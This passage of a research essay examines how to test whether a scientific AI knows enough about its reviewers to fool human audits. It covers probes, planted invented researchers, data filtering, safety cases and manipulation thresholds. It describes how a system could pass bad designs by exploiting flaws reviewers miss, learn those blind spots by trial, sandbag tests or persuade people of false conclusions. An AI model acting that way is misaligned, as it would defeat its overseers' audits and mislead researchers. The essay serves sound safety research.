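If a model names no author correctly across 300 papers, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit applies only to the same prompt and the same kind of paper. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the rule would correctly show that a model gives the right answer less than 0.3% of the time, but it would not show that the model lacks the answer.

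The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 papers come from ten authors and the model has either learned about an author or hasn't, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%.

The rule suits tests in which guessing almost never works. A model that guesses between two authors will be right about half the time, so the tester has to show that its score is close to 50%. A score of exactly 50% on 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%. Narrowing that ten-point margin to two points takes about 2,400 pairs.

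Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

Even a low limit on how often a model reveals knowledge of people may not be low enough for deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that tests often miss failures because people use a deployed model far more than testers did. A model that reveals knowledge of its auditor in 0.5% of its answers has a 22% chance of not revealing it in a 300-trial test. In a million answers, it would reveal that knowledge about 5,000 times.

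Testers also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the limit looks low enough, which makes an ordinary 95% limit unreliable. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output will show a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the tester checks. A tester who has already found that a model recognises universities could use the method to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next output reveals something else, such as knowledge of reviewers.

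### An adversary that learns the facts itself

A tester could search more thoroughly by training a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states. Developers could then train the first model until the adversary fails. A reply in the comments under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano's 2021 post objecting to relying on hidden information, explains why this is difficult.

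If the tester trains the adversary on 5,000 questions about how reviewers respond to papers, the adversary will learn a good deal about reviewers from those questions, and could then answer new ones correctly even if the first model contributed nothing. The tester could limit the adversary's training time or computing power, but the limited adversary might then be unable to decode knowledge of people that the first model does have.

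In theory, mutual information avoids this problem, because it treats the fact as a random variable that the adversary never observes directly. But developers would have to train a model many times in worlds with different humans to measure how much it depends on what humans are like. Control tasks don't help much, because developers can't use random labels to measure how much an adversary has learned about real people.

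Deeb and Roger found a way around the problem for separate facts. They split facts into two groups so that learning one group doesn't help anyone guess the other. One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with the years in which they happened. They retrained a model on one group and tested it on the other. If the model does well on the second group, it must already have held that information.

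The main tests applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion parameters. Retraining the model afterwards on 628 facts it had learned in its original training brought accuracy on the remaining 157 back to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The unlearning had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

A tester could do the same with researchers' employers, provided that the two groups contained no close colleagues. The method doesn't work for general knowledge of people, because how one reviewer reacts to a small sample is evidence of how others will react. However the tester split the people, the adversary could still learn about the second group from the first. This limitation matters because a system would need such general knowledge to mislead an auditor it had never read about.

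### Comparing how fast models learn

A tester could instead measure how quickly a model learns about people from further training. The tester trains the literature-trained model and a matched control on the same examples, such as reviewers' decisions, and compares their scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. Both models can learn from the examples, so if the literature-trained model reaches 70% accuracy after 100 and the control needs 800, the literature-trained model had probably already learned something relevant.

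The result depends heavily on the control. A good control would be a model of the same design, trained on the same papers after the tester had shuffled the names of authors, universities and cited researchers between papers. It would know about as much science but much less about who does what. A network with random weights would be a worse control because it can't read English. However, the model trained on shuffled names would still have learned how scientists argue and what they expect reviewers to object to, so the comparison would miss any knowledge of people that both models share.

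Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. A matched control provides an imperfect baseline. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), the speed of relearning can change even when the model's knowledge and behaviour stay the same.

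### Planting invented researchers

A tester could invent some researchers to rerun a small part of the world with different people, although nobody can rerun all of it. The design below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it on a model trained on scientific literature.

The tester invents 200 researchers and tosses a coin to choose each of their five habits, such as whether they use small or large samples. The tester then writes papers that show these habits without stating them, and adds the papers to the corpus before training. A twin model trains on the same corpus with every habit reversed. An adversary can train on some of the invented researchers and try to predict the habits of the rest. Because the habits are random, the adversary can't infer the remaining ones from its own training, so any success above chance must come from the model.

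This also gives a measurement in bits. Each habit carries one bit, and if the adversary is right 80% of the time, Fano's inequality implies that the model holds at least 0.28 bits per habit, or about 280 bits for all 1,000 habits. Reversing the coin tosses is a further check, because the adversary's predictions should reverse too. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a similar comparison between models trained with and without a particular document.

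The tester should also vary how many papers each invented researcher has. Suppose the tests detect the habits of most researchers with 64 papers and of none with four. Finding nothing about a real researcher with 100 papers would then be fairly good evidence that the model hasn't learned their habits, while finding nothing about one with five papers would be almost no evidence.

Researchers have planted invented people in the training data of general language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used 100,000 of them, each with randomly chosen details such as a date of birth. The closest precedent is *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), a set of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Some were trained on ordinary web text, and others on the same text with added material, including biographies and chat logs, which was repeated up to 256 times.

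The speakers in the chat logs had random usernames, and their personalities showed only in what they said. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a username and ten personalities to choose from, the models did little better than guessing. When they reversed the question, giving a personality and ten usernames, the best result was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times. A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that the models had learned nothing about these speakers. Wei and colleagues therefore treat any such test as only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

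Their results also suggest spreading the planted papers throughout training, because models that saw the material only in the first quarter had lost it by the end. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on documents about made-up people and events, and some of its results suggest that the models relied on the general character of the fictional text and not on the facts in it. The planted papers should therefore have the same style whichever way the coin landed.

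Planting shows how well a test can find the habits of particular people, but a tester can't randomly assign traits that everyone shares. The nearest substitute might be to invent a journal whose reviewers object to something unusual, such as samples with an odd number of animals. If the model predicted this objection for a new paper, it would have learned one of the group's norms.

### Models trained with a subject removed

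Several teams have trained models from scratch on data with one subject filtered out, then measured how easily knowledge of that subject came back. None of them removed knowledge of people, and none used a language model trained only on papers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with general language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4% of documents in the main training set that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The resulting models scored at about chance on the harder version of a test of such knowledge, with no apparent loss in other subjects. They also resisted further training on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

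The filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had a chat model write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A scientific assistant that reads papers would also get bylines, funding statements and sometimes reviewers' comments in its prompt. A test without those documents can't show what such an assistant would do with them.

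Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a very different result for medicine in *DETER*. They removed the documents with the most medical content, amounting to 20% of the tokens, from a collection of educational web pages, then trained the filtered models on PubMed articles until they could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model could. A model with one billion parameters needed only about 0.1 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during the original training raised the figure to 2.1 million.

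Much of this difference probably comes from what the teams measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted text. A model can learn how PubMed articles are usually written from very few examples, without learning much medicine. Also, only the filtered model in the comparison had extra training on PubMed articles, which gave it a chance to adapt to them. A relearning test for knowledge of people should therefore use questions about people and give both models the same training.

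Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. When Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

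Yet a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in unfiltered ones, though it had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. By the same reasoning, a probe that recognises passages about people wouldn't show that a model knows much about people.

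In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on protein sequences, with no prose. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the removed families restored the lost performance at every model size. This training cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of computing time.

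### From biology to people

O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to filter out toxic text, which haven't reliably made models safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Toxicity differs from that kind of knowledge in two ways, because it is a way of behaving and it is spread across the training data. Knowledge of how scientists think differs only in being spread across the data, so these experiments don't show how well filtering would remove it.

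Facts about particular researchers, such as Ito's employer or Brandt's distrust of a certain memory test, are more like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. These facts appear in a limited number of papers, and a filter could find most of them. But nearly every paper shows how scientists defend a method or anticipate an objection. A filter for that kind of knowledge would have to drop or rewrite almost the whole corpus, whereas O'Brien and colleagues dropped only 8.4% of their documents.

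A model can also learn from small remnants of filtered data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's original GPT-2 picked up some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. Related data can help as well. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. A model trained on papers without names or affiliations would have far more than fragments to learn from, so filtering would probably remove general knowledge of people less well than the biology results suggest.

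Filtering also depends on good labels. A classifier can learn to recognise medical terms, but it is hard to say which words in "we therefore repeated the experiment with a larger sample" carry information about reviewers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which training steers the unwanted knowledge into particular parameters, which developers then delete. It cites evidence that this can work even when the labels catch only half of the harmful examples. To remove knowledge of people, developers would still have to decide what to label. If they labelled every sentence that reflects how scientists think, they might also delete much of the model's scientific knowledge.

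## How much knowledge of researchers would undermine the safety argument

Filtering would probably leave a scientific AI with some knowledge of people, so its developers would have to decide how much is acceptable. To decide, they would need both a test score and an argument that connects the score to what could go wrong when people use the system.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

Engineers in other industries make this kind of argument in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers keep one up to date from the start of a system's development until its retirement. AI developers have not reached that standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities keep appearing in AI models and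 make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates four kinds of safety argument with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or unwilling to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service, whose judgement we trust, may tell us that the diamond is secure (deference). The case for human-free scientific AI is mainly an inability argument, because it relies on the system knowing too little about its auditors to fool them. Bengio's Scientist AI would know a lot about people, so the case for it depends mainly on trustworthiness.

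*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to build an inability argument for cyberattacks. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, choose test tasks that stand in for them, set the test conditions, and link the results to the claim that the model is safe. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about its general-purpose Gemini models in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Its researchers tested whether the models could work out facts about their own deployment and find ways around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests very probably couldn't scheme successfully against its developers.

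*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments for manipulation. A direct argument relies on the model trying to manipulate people in tests and failing. The paper's example standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. Even if the model never succeeds, meeting this standard takes about 4,600 independent attempts per task, since 0.999^4,600 ≈ 0.01. Realistic tests of manipulation also need human participants, so this would be expensive.

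An indirect argument relies on the model lacking a skill that manipulation requires, such as theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). The human-free plan depends heavily on this kind of argument. Dassanayake and colleagues consider it weaker because it assumes that developers have thought of every way to manipulate someone. For example, a system might learn from statistics which flaws reviewers overlook, without knowing what reviewers believe.

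Either argument fails if the model is deliberately underperforming. Testers can check for this by adding random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks an ability should only get worse, while one that is hiding it may improve at first. A system without a model of humans would have trouble faking failure, but testers can't assume this because the test is meant to find out whether the system has such a model.

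### What an audit can tolerate

Suppose one in ten of a system's designs is good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass 90 good and 45 bad, so 67% of the passed designs are good. If the system's knowledge of the reviewers raises the pass rate for bad designs to 30%, the reviewers pass 270 bad designs, and only 25% of the passed designs are good.

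Developers can run the calculation backwards to find the highest pass rate for bad designs that still gives the assurance they need:

$$f_{\max}=\frac{g\,p\,(1-q)}{(1-g)\,q}$$

Here g is the share of designs that are good, p is the pass rate for good designs, and q is the required probability that a passed design is good. In the example, g is 0.1 and p is 0.9.

| Required chance that a passed design is good | Highest tolerable pass rate for bad designs |
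|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 30% |

If the developers need 60%, the system's knowledge of reviewers can raise the pass rate for bad designs by at most 1.7 percentage points. The tester would need several hundred bad designs to detect such a small change. If the developers need 90%, this audit isn't good enough even for a system that knows nothing about the reviewers.

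The calculation assumes that the system selects designs that reviewers are likely to pass. If it has learned what reviewers miss but doesn't use that knowledge, the pass rate for bad designs stays at 5%. If it tailors only a fifth of its bad designs to the reviewers, and they pass 30% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall pass rate for bad designs is 10%, and half of the designs that pass are good.

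A system can select for approval without having a hidden goal. Developers reward it for doing so if they train it on reviewers' approval. A model trained on scientific literature might also do it to a small extent just by imitating published papers, since reviewers approved those papers.

### Any information at all

The strictest threshold is no information about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should do human modelling very well to the extent it is a good idea, and avoid it completely to the extent it is a bad one. They therefore think designers should probably choose early. A ban also spares overseers from judging whether a particular thought about people is harmless.

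Almost no scientific model could meet a threshold of zero. In Blevins and Quigley's data, the structure of a single molecule carried about 5.6 bits of information about its author, and Rahbar could tell which university had produced a brain scan without using a trained model. A finite test also can't show that the amount of information is exactly zero. The threshold makes more sense if it applies to the content of the system's reasoning rather than to everything in its data.

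In his 2021 debate with Garrabrant, Shah suggested rating a system's human modelling from 0 to 10, because he thought treating it as all or nothing led people to say too many false things. A physics system would be near the bottom and a marketing system much higher.

A scale allows for small amounts of harmless knowledge, but it can hide what the knowledge is about. Shah guesses that grading a system's reasoning would increase its information about humans tenfold for physics and by 1% for marketing. Both increases could be the same amount of information. If the physics system started with 100 bits and the marketing system with 90,000, each would gain 900.

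The physics system would still have far less human information than the marketing system. But the 900 bits it gained would be about how people judge scientific reasoning, which is what its auditors do. Garrabrant similarly agreed that the feedback would hardly change the marketing system's total, but thought it might still bring that system somewhat closer to manipulation.

### A number of bits

A limit in bits is more precise than a scale, and the data-processing inequality can sometimes show that a representation stays below the limit. But a bit about citation style counts the same as a bit about what a reviewer overlooks. Suppose a model has learned which of 16 equally common citation styles each of 2,000 researchers uses. This knowledge amounts to 8,000 bits and probably doesn't help the model fool anyone.

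Now suppose that every bad design has one of 20 equally common flaws, and the reviewers always catch 19 of them and always miss the other. They therefore pass 5% of bad designs, as in the audit example. Identifying the flaw they miss takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The table shows what happens if the system uses what it knows about the reviewers to choose the flaw in each bad design.

| What the system knows | Bits | Bad designs passed | Chance that a passed design is good |
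|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reviewers | 0 | 5% | 67% |
| A guess that is right 10% of the time | 0.03 | 10% | 50% |
| Ten flaws that include the missed one | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Five flaws that include the missed one | 2 | 20% | 33% |
| The missed flaw | 4.3 | 100% | 9% |

The second row describes a system that favours one flaw, which has a 10% chance of being the one reviewers miss, while each of the other 19 has a 4.7% chance. This knowledge amounts to only 0.03 bits, but it does as much damage as knowing which half of the list contains the missed flaw, which is a whole bit. To guarantee that a passed design is good at least half the time, the developers would have to limit the system's knowledge of the missed flaw to about 0.03 bits, less than a hundredth of what a single molecule revealed about its author.

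Real reviewers are less predictable than this, and a system may not be able to choose its flaws freely. Still, any limit on total bits that allows 8,000 bits about citation styles also allows 4.3 bits about the missed flaw. A limit in bits is therefore useful only if developers first specify what the bits are about.

### Predicting researchers' judgements

The ability to predict reviewers' verdicts is more relevant to an audit. But overall accuracy is misleading, because a system that can tell good designs from bad ones can predict most verdicts without having learned anything about reviewers. In the example, suppose such a system predicts that reviewers will pass every good design and reject every bad one. Its predictions are correct for 90% of the good designs and 95% of the bad ones, or 94.5% overall.

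If the system also knows which flaw the reviewers miss, it can predict every verdict on a bad design, and its overall accuracy rises by only 4.5 percentage points, to 99%. But a system that used this knowledge could reduce the chance that a passed design is good from 67% to 9%.

A tester should therefore use only flawed papers. They could give the model pairs of papers, matched by subject and severity of the flaw, and ask it to predict which paper in each pair got past reviewers. Random guessing would be right half the time. Nobody appears to have run this test on a model trained on scientific literature.

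Published examples include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so the test leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed yet, and a system could do the most harm with those. The tester could partly solve this by planting new flaws in sound papers and sending the papers to reviewers, but the tester would still have to think of the flaws. The result would also apply only to similar reviewers. If the developers' own auditors overlook different things, a model that predicts journal reviewers well may not be able to predict the auditors.

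### Changing researchers' judgements

A threshold based on how much a model changes people's judgements is closer to the harm. Google DeepMind (2026) measures this change by recording people's attitudes, then randomly assigning them either to talk with an AI model, which may be explicitly instructed to steer them, or to a comparison group without AI. It then records their attitudes again and gives them a chance to act on those attitudes. It assesses both how effective the model's manipulation is and how likely the model is to attempt it.

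Persuasion doesn't necessarily require much knowledge of people, though. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a general chat model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models substantially raised or lowered belief in the theory, depending on their instructions, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. The paper cites evidence that language models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence. A scientific AI should be good at that, so it might be persuasive without knowing much about people.

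We also want a scientific AI to change researchers' minds when it is right, so the threshold should limit its ability to persuade them of false conclusions. A tester could have the system argue for both true and false findings to researchers who don't know which are which. If it raises acceptance of both equally, its success at persuading them is no evidence that it is right.

Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracies. This is encouraging, but it supports the part of a safety case that argues a model can be trusted to follow an instruction not to mislead people, rather than the part that argues it is unable to mislead them.

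A system could also defeat an audit while staying below any threshold for persuasion. The system that chose the flaw its reviewers always miss didn't have to persuade them or even talk to them.

### Manipulation thresholds in safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks describing which abilities would require extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework doesn't specify how many people the model would have to influence, or by how much. Google classifies this as a misuse risk, so the level mainly covers someone using the model against other people rather than the model misleading its own auditors.

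A lower threshold in the same framework, for stealth and situational awareness, is more relevant to the human-free plan. A model reaches this threshold if it can use details of its deployment and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk that the model will act against its developers' wishes.

If a model reaches none of the critical levels, Google considers its risk acceptable because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute to serious harm. This is an inability argument. Google normally prepares a full safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. Version 3.1 of the framework dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4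 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation and loss of control separately.

OpenAI has moved away from a manipulation threshold. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities, but not persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

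OpenAI did list sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards as areas for further research. Both are relevant to a system that misleads its auditors. The framework may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it.

Both companies' frameworks cover what a model can do but set no limit on what it may know about people. That is reasonable for general models, which learn a great deal about people during training. But a scientific AI could stay below every level in both frameworks and still know what its reviewers overlook, so passing those tests wouldn't show that human audits are independent.

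### Learning about people in use

All of these thresholds measure what a system knows or can do at the time of the test. A system that starts with no knowledge of its reviewers, but sees and remembers their verdicts, could try each of the 20 flaws in turn until a bad design passed. This would take 10.5 bad designs on average and at most 20. A very simple program could do this, so a low score at the start offers little protection.

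A threshold for how quickly a system learns about people would take this into account. It would also apply to documents in the system's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could use biological knowledge when someone supplied it. But a good scientific AI should learn quickly from a few examples, so limiting its learning speed in general would make it worse at science.

A more informative test would give the system two puzzles with the same structure, such as finding the one flaw in 20 that reviewers miss and finding the one catalyst in 20 that works. If the system consistently finds the flaw in fewer attempts, it probably already knows something about reviewers. If both puzzles take the same number of attempts, it may be learning about reviewers just as it learns about anything else, but it can still learn what they miss.

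Developers could instead limit what the system can learn. They could withhold the verdicts from it, clear its memory between audits, or rotate reviewers who overlook different things. These are control measures, and a safety case that relied on them would have to show that they worked. Developers would also have to avoid training later versions on the verdicts, because training on them would have the same effect as letting the system remember them.

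### Matching thresholds to premises

Each premise of the argument for human-free AI needs its own threshold.

| Premise | Suitable threshold | Example of a finding it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits stay independent | The highest tolerable pass rate for bad designs | The model recognises laboratories by their writing |
| Manipulation is difficult | The largest tolerable shift towards false conclusions | The model predicts which flaws reviewers miss |
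| Bugs do less harm | No usable measure of what people value | The model knows who wrote most papers |
| Agent-like parts are unlikely | No simulation of people pursuing goals | The model knows which laboratories report small samples |
| Overseers can spot forbidden thinking | No thinking about people at all | The model carries information about authors but never uses it |

If a probe can identify a paper's laboratory from a model's representation, that doesn't by itself refute any of these premises. If erasing the laboratory's identity changes the model's predictions, the last premise is doubtful, but audits may still be independent. If the model can predict which flaws reviewers miss, audits could be compromised, even if the model couldn't persuade a reviewer in an argument.

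Weakening one premise can also weaken others. If a system can persuade reviewers of false conclusions, manipulation is easier and the reviewers' approval is less informative.

Thresholds for knowledge of researchers would miss the danger from a system that understands agents in general. During the debate between Shah and Garrabrant, an audience member pointed out that such a system might attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was less worrying than reasoning about humans, but still a concern. Shah agreed that developers following this plan should probably exclude such reasoning too. They would then need to test for knowledge of goals and planning as well as people.

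### Whether a threshold can hold

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely mainly on inability arguments at first, but not permanently, because models will eventually cross the thresholds. This has already happened with cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a general model, was the company's first model to meet its critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards.

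Dassanayake and colleagues likewise expect inability arguments about manipulation to fail once systems become sufficiently advanced. They recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a buffer for later improvements, such as new tools and further training. But they note that abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, so a buffer based on past progress may be too small. Tools can add knowledge even faster. A scientific AI that scored zero on every test of knowledge about reviewers could look up their papers and published reviews as soon as it had web access.

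A threshold could still hold, partly because developers can repeat their tests. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn it when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It also tries to test models with the kinds of tools that people are likely to add. Developers of a scientific AI could similarly test the complete system, including its search tools and memory, and repeat the tests whenever they change any part of it.

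A scientific AI also has a narrower job than the general models behind these predictions. If Shah is right that a system's task largely determines how much it models people, a larger protein model may get better at proteins without learning more about people. He gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of superhuman science without human modelling. But he would have bet that an AI could not be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people.

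A threshold is therefore more likely to hold for narrow models trained on measurements than for a general scientific assistant that reads papers and talks to researchers. For such an assistant, developers could reasonably claim that a particular version, with particular tools and no access to its auditors' verdicts, knows too little to defeat a particular audit. They would have to make the case again if any of those conditions changed. If they expected the assistant to learn about its auditors anyway, they would need to show that their controls would stop it from exploiting what it learned, or that it would have no reason to try.
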